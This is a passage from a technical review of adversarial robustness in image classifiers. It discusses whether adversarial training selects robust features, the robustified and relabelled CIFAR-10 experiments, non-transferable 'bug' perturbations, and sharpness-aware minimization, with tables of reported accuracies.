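The theory starts adversarial training from standard-trained weights, whereas researchers usually start from random ones. This seems to matter little for accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-34 reached 46.0% robust accuracy from standard-trained weights and 45.7% from random ones. Theory and practice differ more on clean accuracy. In the theory, removing the mixtures barely lowers it, but in the run that started from standard-trained weights, it fell from 93.9% to 73.7%. So either real mixtures carry information that the network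 can't replace, or adversarial training does more than remove them.

Whether adversarial training cleans features or selects among them also depends on what counts as a feature. The dense direction, the sum of all the w∗ⱼMⱼ, correlates with the label, and a small perturbation can reverse it. It is therefore a useful, non-robust feature of the data under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, adversarial training cleans the neurons in this model through a kind of selection, because it removes the network's reliance on that feature.

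### Selection: strong, rare features against weak, common ones

The selection account is still a common explanation of adversarial training, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). But linear examples, such as the task of Tsipras and colleagues, do not show whether gradient descent would make the same selection in a network with hidden neurons.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, address this with a small convolutional network. Their artificial images consist of patches. Every class has one robust feature u and one non-robust feature v, all at right angles to one another, and each patch contains one of the two plus noise. They make two assumptions about the data:

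- Robust features are stronger. The strength α of u in a patch is much greater than the strength β of v, which is comparable to the noise and to the attacker's budget.
- Non-robust features are denser. They occupy so many patches that the sum of β³ over their patches is much greater than the sum of α³ over the others. (The proof allows other exponents of at least 3.)

A cat's ears stand out but fill only a few patches of a picture, while faint texture covers most of it. The simulation represents this with one patch that contains the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen that contain the non-robust feature at strength 1. The sum of cubed strengths is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. An attacker can change the feature in each patch by up to 1.2, which is enough to reverse the non-robust feature but only reduces the robust one from 2 to 0.8.

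The cubes come from the activation function, which is cubic for small inputs. A filter's weights can be written as Au + Bv. Early in standard training, each step increases A in proportion to A² times the sum of α³, and B in proportion to B² times the sum of β³. Each coefficient grows faster as it gets larger, so B outgrows A. By the time B is large, the network classifies the training images correctly, the gradient has almost vanished, and A has hardly grown. Li and Li prove that the network then has nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

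Adversarial training starts the same way. The attack is a single gradient step. While the weights are small, the gradient is small too, so the perturbations have little effect and B grows first. Once B is large enough, the attack cancels the non-robust feature in every weak patch. Those patches then contribute nothing to the gradient, and B stops growing. The strong patches keep at least a fraction 1 − ε/α of their signal, so A continues to grow and eventually becomes much larger than B. In the simulation, the change came around epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and robust accuracy was zero until then.

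Even here, the network keeps its fragile features but stops strengthening them, and the robust ones outgrow them. By contrast, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* found that adversarial training of a toy network that reconstructs its input dropped exactly the 70 features, out of 100, that the experiment had made weak.

The papers by Li and Li and by Allen-Zhu and Li (Yuanzhi Li co-wrote both) disagree most sharply about what standard networks contain. In Li and Li's account, standard training learns non-robust features faster than robust ones, so a standard network should contain almost no robust features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, adversarial training cleans up features that standard training has already learned, so a standard network should already contain most of what a robust network uses.

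In Li and Li's model, networks learn non-robust features before robust ones, but Tsilivis and Kempe found the reverse in networks close to the kernel limit. Li and Li's result depends on the density assumption. With the same activation function but only five weak patches in their simulation, the sums would be 8 for the robust feature and 5 for the weak patches, so the robust feature would have the advantage from the start.

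Li and Li looked for the same pattern in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They inverted images through a standard network to represent non-robust features and through an adversarially trained one to represent robust features, then tracked how well new networks classified each kind of image during training. Standard training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust images, and adversarial training mainly improved it on the robust ones. This agrees with the theory, but the test is partly circular because it defines robust features as whatever an adversarially trained network responds to. Adversarial training might well produce the same curves if it only cleaned a network's neurons.

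The proof covers two-layer networks and one-step attacks, and Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work. It also assumes that both kinds of feature are almost perfectly predictive, so a network can switch from one to the other without losing clean accuracy. The older linear task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, is closer in this respect to what happens on photographs.

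### Features shared by several classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, present evidence that adversarial training eventually drops even some helpful robust features, which would not happen if it selected features by robustness alone. The paper studies robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

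They distinguish features specific to one class from those that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To measure how much a network relies on shared features, they attack the test images and record how much each unit in the representation layer adds to the score of the correct class. They average these contributions over the images of each class to get one list per class. They then compute the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. The sum, called the class attribution similarity, can range from 0 to 90 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

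The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different L-infinity budgets. With a budget of 8/255, the best checkpoint of a small residual network came at epoch 108 of 200.

| Training budget | Similarity, epoch 10 | Similarity, best checkpoint | Similarity, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
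| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a change in what reduces the loss. Early in training, features shared between classes and features specific to one class both reduce it. Later, most of the remaining loss comes from scores that are too high for the wrong classes, and a wheel detector raises the score for "truck" on every picture of a car. Dropping the detector lowers the training loss, but it also removes evidence that the car isn't a frog or a bird.

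The conflict can be calculated exactly in a linear model with three classes. Each class has a feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. When present, a feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss is the negative of the margin, which is the correct score minus the highest wrong score. An image of class 1 contains both features that class 1 shares. Both raise the score of class 1, but each also raises the score of one other class. The larger of the two raises the highest wrong score as much as it raises the correct score, so only the smaller one adds to the margin, and its average is μ − σ/√π. The attack lowers the margin by a further 2ε. A unit of weight on the shared features therefore adds μ − σ/√π − 2ε to the average margin, compared with μ − 2ε for a class's own feature.

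With μ = σ = 1, training gives the shared features no weight once ε exceeds about 0.22, while the class-specific features keep some weight up to 0.5. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that throughout this range, increasing the weight on the shared features, up to the weight on the class-specific ones, makes the correct class more likely to outscore any given rival under attack. The proof doesn't cover accuracy, which requires outscoring both rivals at once. All the features in this model are robust, but minimizing the training loss leads to a poor choice among them.

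This account would also explain why soft labels help. A soft label for a car might give some probability to "truck", so a wheel detector increases the loss less. When Wei and colleagues took the labels partly from a teacher network, the similarity score hardly differed between the best and last checkpoints. In fast adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack, robust accuracy can suddenly collapse to nearly zero. When this happened, the similarity score fell to 2.1.

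The evidence that losing shared features causes robust overfitting is so far only correlational. At 8/255 the last checkpoint is more robust than the network at epoch 10, even though its similarity score is little more than half as high, so the score can't be what mainly determines robustness. Soft labels change other things about training besides the use of shared features. A more direct test would keep the score high without soft labels and check whether robust accuracy still declines.

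Standard networks had much lower scores than adversarially trained ones usually do, though Wei and colleagues measured the standard networks on clean images. If the difference is real, adversarial training at first makes a network rely more on shared features. Deleting fragile features alone wouldn't obviously do that. If adversarial training runs too long, it then reverses much of the change. Two networks trained by the same method may therefore rely on different robust features just because one stopped training earlier.

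## Training normally on a data set of robust features

If a network resists attack because it relies on robust features, a network with only robust features to learn from should become robust without adversarial training. Researchers cannot edit a photograph's features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to determine which patterns to keep. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training image with an altered one, trained a new network on the altered images in the standard way, and attacked it on the original test images. Only the training images changed, so any gain in robustness must come from them.

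### Building the robustified data set

The altered images should satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathcal D}_R}[y\,f(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[y\,f(x)]\ \text{ for } f\in F_C,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\mathcal D}_R}[y\,f(x)]=0\ \text{ for every other } f,$$

where D is the original data, D̂_R the robustified data and F_C the set of features that the adversarially trained network C uses. Features that C uses should predict the label as well as before, and all other features should not predict it at all. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues take F_C to be the activations in the representation layer, because the classifier's scores are weighted sums of these. With g(x) for the activations, the procedure is:

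1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x and its label, for example a horse. This is the target.
3. Draw another training image at random, whatever its class, for example a truck. This is the starting point.
4. Alter the pixels of the truck by gradient descent to make ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where x_r is the altered image. This takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1. Colour values must stay between 0 and 1, but the total change has no limit.
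5. Store the result with the label "horse", and repeat for every training image.

The zero in the formula comes from the random starting point. Some of the truck's patterns may survive in the finished image, but they turn up equally often under every label because the starting images are unrelated to the labels. This works only if matching the representation doesn't change the features outside F_C. Ilyas and colleagues state this as an assumption. They couldn't enforce it because they had no access to those features.

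The control experiment used the same procedure, but with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. The resulting images tend to look like the starting image, so an image labelled "horse" that started as a truck would still look like a truck to a person. The table gives the accuracy of four networks on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with robust accuracy measured under L2 attacks.

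| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, non-robust set (control) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Normal training on the robustified set gave more than half the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the smaller perturbation budget, and less than a third at the larger one. The control images were made by the same kind of inversion from the same kind of random starting points, and the network trained on them lost a similar amount of clean accuracy but gained no robustness. The difference must therefore come from which network supplied the representation.

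Starting from random noise instead of photographs, and taking ten times as many steps, gave almost the same robust accuracy at 0.25 but raised it to 29.40% at 0.5. Perhaps noise leaves fewer misleading patterns than an unrelated photograph does.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure resembles distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate a trained one. The altered images might therefore encode the trained network's weights instead of features that any network could learn. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture, which would be hard to explain if the images encoded only the weights.

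### Perturbed images with the attacker's labels

The robustified set shows the effect of making non-robust features useless, but not that those features were useful to begin with. A standard network might be fragile because of accidents in its training data. To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built data sets in which they were meant to be the only features that help classify ordinary images.

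For each training image, they chose a target class t and ran 100 steps of PGD against a standard network, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the image as t. They stored the perturbed image with the label t. To a person, the image still looks like its original class, so the label seems wrong. In one version, t was a random class. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer".

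They then trained new networks on these sets in the standard way and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images. They did the same, using an L2 budget of 3, with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect".

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
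| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55% (random labels) and 44% (permuted labels) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected separately, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of the original test images.

Engstrom and colleagues explain why this result means the perturbations don't exploit only patterns that matched the training labels by luck. If they did, a new network would learn those patterns from the perturbed images and fail on the test set.

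The experiment also helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make a data set with permuted labels, then trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture did on the ordinary test set, the more often perturbations made for the ResNet-50 also fooled a standard network of that architecture. This would be expected if different standard networks learn similar non-robust features. Kumano et al. (2024) later proved in *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* that, for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise from them.

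### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

Robust features could also explain the success with random labels, because a small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly even though it can't reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with an attacker who can change it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. The attack then moves the feature 0.1 towards each image's assigned label, so the average of y·f(x) rises from 0 to 0.1.

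In the training set, the sign of the feature still matches the label only half the time, but a classifier that learns even a small positive weight on this feature, and nothing else, will classify every ordinary cat and dog correctly. Good test accuracy could therefore come from faint traces of robust features alone.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of this happens. He took the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 as his features. Because the scores are linear, he could calculate exactly how they respond to the worst perturbation within an L2 budget of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only these ten features. After training with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the original test set.

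Goh compares this figure with 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Leaked robust features can account for about a quarter of the random-label experiment's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. Goh points out that this is a lower bound, because a nonlinear classifier might extract more.

With permuted labels, leakage lowers the new network's accuracy. Every cat is labeled "deer", so its robust features are strongly correlated with the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't change that. In the two-class example, the perturbation only raises y·f(x) from −1 to −0.9. A network that learned this feature would give it a negative weight and misclassify every ordinary image. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% after training with permuted labels, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for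 most of the accuracy in this version.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked which kind of feature the new network relied on. A network that learned only robust features from the permuted set would label an ordinary cat a deer, so they tested on ordinary images with both the correct and the shifted labels. The network's predictions matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted ones 16.2% of the time. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. So the robust features in such a set are easy enough to learn, but the new network mostly used other features when the perturbations came from a standard network.

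### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations aren't needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, leaving the images unaltered and using its wrong labels. A new network trained on them reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

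Wallace had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly. He argues that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are another example of this process, known as distillation.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the description but not the conclusion. If a network labels a horse as a frog because of the green background, a new network trained on that label can learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true. In their view, the second network learns useful features from the first, which was their original hypothesis. If the first network's mistakes came from useless patterns, the second would learn nothing useful from them.

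The permuted set also differs from Wallace's in a way that weakens his objection. His wrong labels depend on how the first network classified each picture, so the labels themselves carry information about that network. In the permuted set, each label depends only on the picture's original class, so all information about the network must come through the perturbations. They have to carry enough of it to outweigh robust features that point to the wrong answer.

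The relabelling experiments give solid evidence that standard networks use non-robust features that predict the label. The claim that removing those features is enough to make a network robust depends instead on the experiment with the robustified data set, whose result has been harder to reproduce.

### The robustified set under AutoAttack

Ilyas and colleagues tested their network using PGD with up to 2,500 steps, and also tried a second loss function. With a budget of 0.25, accuracy levelled off at about 48% under both attacks. Checking that an attack has converged is a standard precaution, but *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist also includes using a diverse set of attacks. Ilyas and colleagues used only attacks that follow the gradient.

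In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. They used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained under the L-infinity norm to make a robustified version of CIFAR-10, then trained four kinds of network on it. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same architectures on the original images. The table gives accuracy against 20-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

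| Network | Robustified set: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet-20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

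Three of the four networks trained on the robustified set looked more robust under PGD than their adversarially trained counterparts, which is itself suspicious. They had almost no robustness under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained networks kept most of theirs.

The cause was overconfidence, which had flattened the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually climbs. AutoAttack's second version of PGD gets around this with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

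$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here the z's are the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and the third-highest score. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the network far more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged, so the attack still has a usable gradient. The small convolutional network kept about 52% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but less than 0.1% under each of the other three, so successful perturbations existed within the budget and PGD had missed them.

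Tsilivis and colleagues tracked the networks during training and saw the flat regions form. On correctly classified test images, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero, but on misclassified ones both kept growing. During adversarial training, the loss fell on both kinds of image.

They also tested the data set that Ilyas and colleagues had released, which comes from a network trained under the L2 norm. At an L2 budget of about 0.5, robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0.2% to 6.9%, depending on the architecture. At about 0.25, it ranged from 7% to 26%, well below the 48% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported.

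### How much of the failure comes from the training recipe

Li and colleagues objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had not used data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting training images. They trained a network on an L2 robustified set with different kinds of augmentation and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 4/255 |
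|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

With ordinary augmentation, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with weaker attacks. Their result at this budget therefore seems roughly right.

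The result with the second loss that Ilyas and colleagues used supports the same conclusion. This was the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. It doesn't go flat when the network is confident, so overconfidence of the kind that Tsilivis and colleagues found should have caused a large drop in accuracy with this loss, but accuracy hardly changed.

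Other differences in training may have mattered too. Li and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, while Tsilivis and colleagues trained most of their CIFAR-10 networks for 2,000, which gave the networks far more time to become overconfident. They also chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under attacks like PGD, which could favour networks with masked gradients. Li and colleagues leave open why augmentation helps so much. It may just make the training images harder to memorise.

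Even with augmentation, standard training on the robustified set reaches only about 20% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 70.90% for adversarial training. The gap is wider at the conventional L-infinity budget of 8/255, where *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0% for standard training on the robustified set and 61.6% for adversarial training in a replication.

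### Learning the same images without labels

Li and colleagues also tested whether robustified images produce robust networks under self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. They used diffusion models, contrastive learning (which trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar representations) and masked image modelling (which trains it to fill in hidden patches). They then used the labels to fit a linear classifier to each network's representation.

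With the robustified images, every method, including supervised learning, kept at least 79% of the clean accuracy it reached with ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With images made using a standard network, the lowest share was 31%. But the robustness did not transfer to the newly trained networks. Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the least robust of the four methods had 0.23% accuracy. When the robustified images came from a network made robust through contrastive learning, the lowest accuracy was 1.16%.

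Li and colleagues conclude that the supposedly robust features aren't robust in general, but they may be expecting too much of the data set. Its construction makes traces of the starting image useless for predicting the label, but doesn't erase them. Supervised training encourages a network to ignore faint truck patterns in a picture labelled "horse". Training that never uses the label doesn't, and a network that has to reconstruct the picture may even need those patterns. The self-supervised networks could therefore have learned many fragile patterns from images in which only robust features reliably predicted the label.

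Their results are stronger evidence against a broad reading of the relabelling experiment. Perturbations that fooled one supervised architecture usually fooled others, but they transferred poorly to networks trained by a different method, even when the architecture was the same. Another test used a non-robust data set made by attacking a contrastive network. Contrastive learning on this set reached 60% accuracy, compared with 19% for supervised learning and less for the other two methods. So networks seem to share non-robust features mainly when they are trained by the same method.

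### The missing robustness

Part of the shortfall comes from the data set itself. Ilyas and colleagues also robustified the test images and attacked their network at an L2 budget of 0.25. Robust accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified images it had trained on, 62.49% on robustified test images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Accuracy fell about 15 points between the training images and new ones, and another 14 because ordinary images differ from robustified ones.

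These losses would arise even if the hypothesis were entirely correct. Adversarial training keeps generating new attacked versions of each image, whereas the robustified set has only one fixed version of each. A network that fits 50,000 fixed images may well learn the right features imperfectly. The inversion may also leave some fragile features in the images, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* attributes the remaining gap to these features.

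But we would also expect the shortfall if adversarial training did something more, such as flattening the network's response around each image or removing weaknesses unrelated to useful features. Standard training doesn't directly encourage either, whatever the images contain. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because an imperfect robustified set and the lack of a second mechanism would both leave a gap.

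The causal claim about features therefore holds in a limited form. Changing only the images, and not the training method, can give some robustness to a network that would otherwise have none, and the control links this gain to the robust network's representation. Engstrom and colleagues use this result to reject any claim that a standard ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or an oversized network, causes vulnerability regardless of the data. Their argument holds for small L2 budgets but has little support at an L∞ budget of 8/255, where a normally trained network has almost no robustness even when trained on robustified images.

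The experiment tells us less about how adversarial training works, because it defines "robust features" as whatever an adversarially trained network represents. The data set therefore can't show whether adversarial training created those features, cleaned them up, or used ones that a standard network already has.

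## Attacks that exploit no feature of the data

The relabelling experiments show only that the perturbations ordinary PGD finds can contain useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network, but a new network learns nothing about the true classes from them.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran suggests that when PGD pushes a picture of a dog towards "airplane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is a feature of the data, so other networks will respond to it too. To keep such features out, he trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights, and minimised

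$$L(f(x+\delta),t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i(x+\delta),y).$$

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct class, and the fᵢ are the extra networks. The first term pushes f towards t, while the second keeps the fᵢ on y. Adding blue would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack has to search for a change that affects only f.

The table gives the share of attacks that fooled f, and the share that made another freshly trained ResNet-18 predict the same target class.

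| Budget | Attack | Fools f | Transfers to a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran then repeated the permuted-label experiment, in which every image gets the label of the next class. A new network trained on images with PGD perturbations under the L-infinity budget reached 23.7% accuracy on the correct labels of ordinary test images. A network trained on images with his perturbations reached 2.5% and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It had learned the shifted labels as a person would from those images, for example by labeling cats as "deer".

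This result alone doesn't prove that the perturbations contained no features of the data, because the visible features all predicted the shifted label and might have masked a weak signal. Random labels make a cleaner test because no visible feature predicts them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Jennifer Crawford and colleagues, reports this test. A network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations with random labels scored 62.0% on the original test set, while one trained on perturbations of Nakkiran's kind scored 11.3%, barely better than guessing.

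Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile features to exploit. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch, but to fit the wrong labels it later had to change its answer over very short distances, which made it fragile.

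Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed features were the only cause. They argued that fixing such bugs won't be enough, because attacks that exploit useful features will remain. They also saw support for their account in the fact that Nakkiran's perturbations didn't transfer, since new networks learned nothing from these perturbations and weren't fooled by them either.

Both sides therefore accept that bugs exist. It is harder to tell how often ordinary attacks use them and whether adversarial training protects against them.

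### Measuring how much an attack changes the features

To detect adversarial bugs, the successful perturbations that use no feature of the data, Crawford and colleagues retrain the attacked network four times from different random weights and average the four networks' predicted probabilities. If this ensemble f̃ sees a real difference between the original and perturbed images, they infer that the attack altered features of the data. If it sees almost none, they infer that the attack exploited a blind spot of one network. Their score is

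$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. Dividing by this average corrects for the ensemble's confidence, since a more confident ensemble gives larger distances between images of different classes. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing a typical dog image with a typical airplane image would.

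Requiring a score near zero is a strict standard. Suppose the ensemble gives an ordinary image of a dog a 98% probability of "dog" and 2% of "airplane", and the reverse for an ordinary image of an airplane. An attack on the dog image that raises "airplane" from 2% to 6% scores about 0.10, and one that raises it to 30% scores about 0.38, even though the ensemble still classifies the image as "dog". A perturbation that doesn't fool the other networks may therefore still not count as a bug.

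The inference assumes that networks retrained from different random weights rely on the same features. Crawford and colleagues support this with earlier findings that retrained networks, especially convolutional ones, often have very similar decision boundaries. They also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to perturbed images, since a network trained with these changes should favour features that survive them. Ordinary PGD images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images perturbed by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to their original class.

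### How the mix changes with the budget

Crawford and colleagues attacked standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD towards a random wrong class. The adversarially trained network had a training budget of 8/255. The last two columns give the share of successful attacks that scored below each threshold.

| Network | L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
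|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Small attacks on the standard network mostly exploit bugs, and large ones almost always alter features. With adversarial training, this shift happens at much larger perturbation budgets.

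At 5/255, bugs make up a larger share of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one, but only because so few attacks on the adversarially trained network succeed. If a score below 0.10 counts as a bug, then after allowing for clean accuracy, bugs make the adversarially trained network misclassify about 4 of every 100 test images, compared with 13 or 14 for the standard network. At its training budget of 8/255, it misclassifies about 10 of every 100 images because of bugs and 17 because of altered features. Adversarial training therefore makes bugs harder to exploit but doesn't remove them.

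The shares describe the attacks PGD finds, which may differ from the attacks that exist. At 8/255, only 0.2% of successful attacks on the standard network scored below 0.10, yet Nakkiran found non-transferable perturbations for nearly every image at the same budget. PGD keeps lowering its loss after the prediction has changed, so at a large budget it will alter features even where a bug would have been enough. A low share of bugs at such a budget therefore doesn't mean that the network has few of them.

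To measure the robustness of the features separately, Crawford and colleagues searched along the ensemble's gradient for the smallest perturbation that fools the attacked network. This should keep the search from exploiting blind spots that only the attacked network has. Under the L-infinity norm, the perturbations averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) for the standard network and 0.051 (about 13/255) for the adversarially trained one. Under the L2 norm, they averaged 0.38 and 1.61. On the SVHN house numbers, adversarial training raised the L-infinity average only from 0.021 to 0.045.

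Adversarial training seems to make an attacker need a larger change both to alter the features and to exploit a bug. A method that had only one of these effects would help show how much each contributes to robustness.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that perturbs a network's weights instead of its inputs. Its objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon;x,y)\Big],$$

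where ρ limits the size of the weight perturbation ϵ. Each training step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Training therefore favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. SAM's inventors wanted better accuracy on ordinary test images, and the network never sees an attacked one.

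SAM nevertheless gives some robustness. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD at 1/255. Robust accuracy rose from 37.9% with ordinary training to 56.4% with SAM at ρ = 0.4, while clean accuracy went from 94.5% to 94.7%. Under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of about 0.125, robust accuracy rose from 31.7% to 51.8%. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached 81.8% robust accuracy at the 1/255 test budget, but only 84.5% clean accuracy.

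Zhang and colleagues argue that SAM teaches a network to use more robust features. A layer that computes Wx produces Wx + Wδ if the input changes by δ, and Wx + δx if its weights change by δ. Both changes disturb the layer's output, so a network that tolerates one may tolerate the other.

They also analyse the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong value and many weak ones, and calculate the ratio of the weight on the strong value to the total weight on the weak ones. Adversarial training with a budget ε below the weak values' mean η multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε). SAM with a small weight perturbation ϵ multiplies it by about 1 + 2ϵ²/3. With η = 0.1, adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 doubles the ratio, while a weight perturbation of 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%. The theory predicts the correct direction but gives little reason to expect a large effect, and Zhang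 and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only a simple linear model.

Crawford and colleagues tested the claim by repeating their measurements on a ResNet-50 trained with SAM at ρ = 0.3. The smallest feature-altering perturbation was 0.013, the same as for the standard network, but the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255 and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. On SVHN, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

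They conclude that SAM removes bugs but leaves the features about as fragile as before. When they moved attacked images in random directions, the loss for the target class rose steeply around bugs, but no more steeply around feature-based attacks than around ordinary images. Bugs therefore seem to occupy narrow pits in the loss, which SAM might remove by training for flatness.

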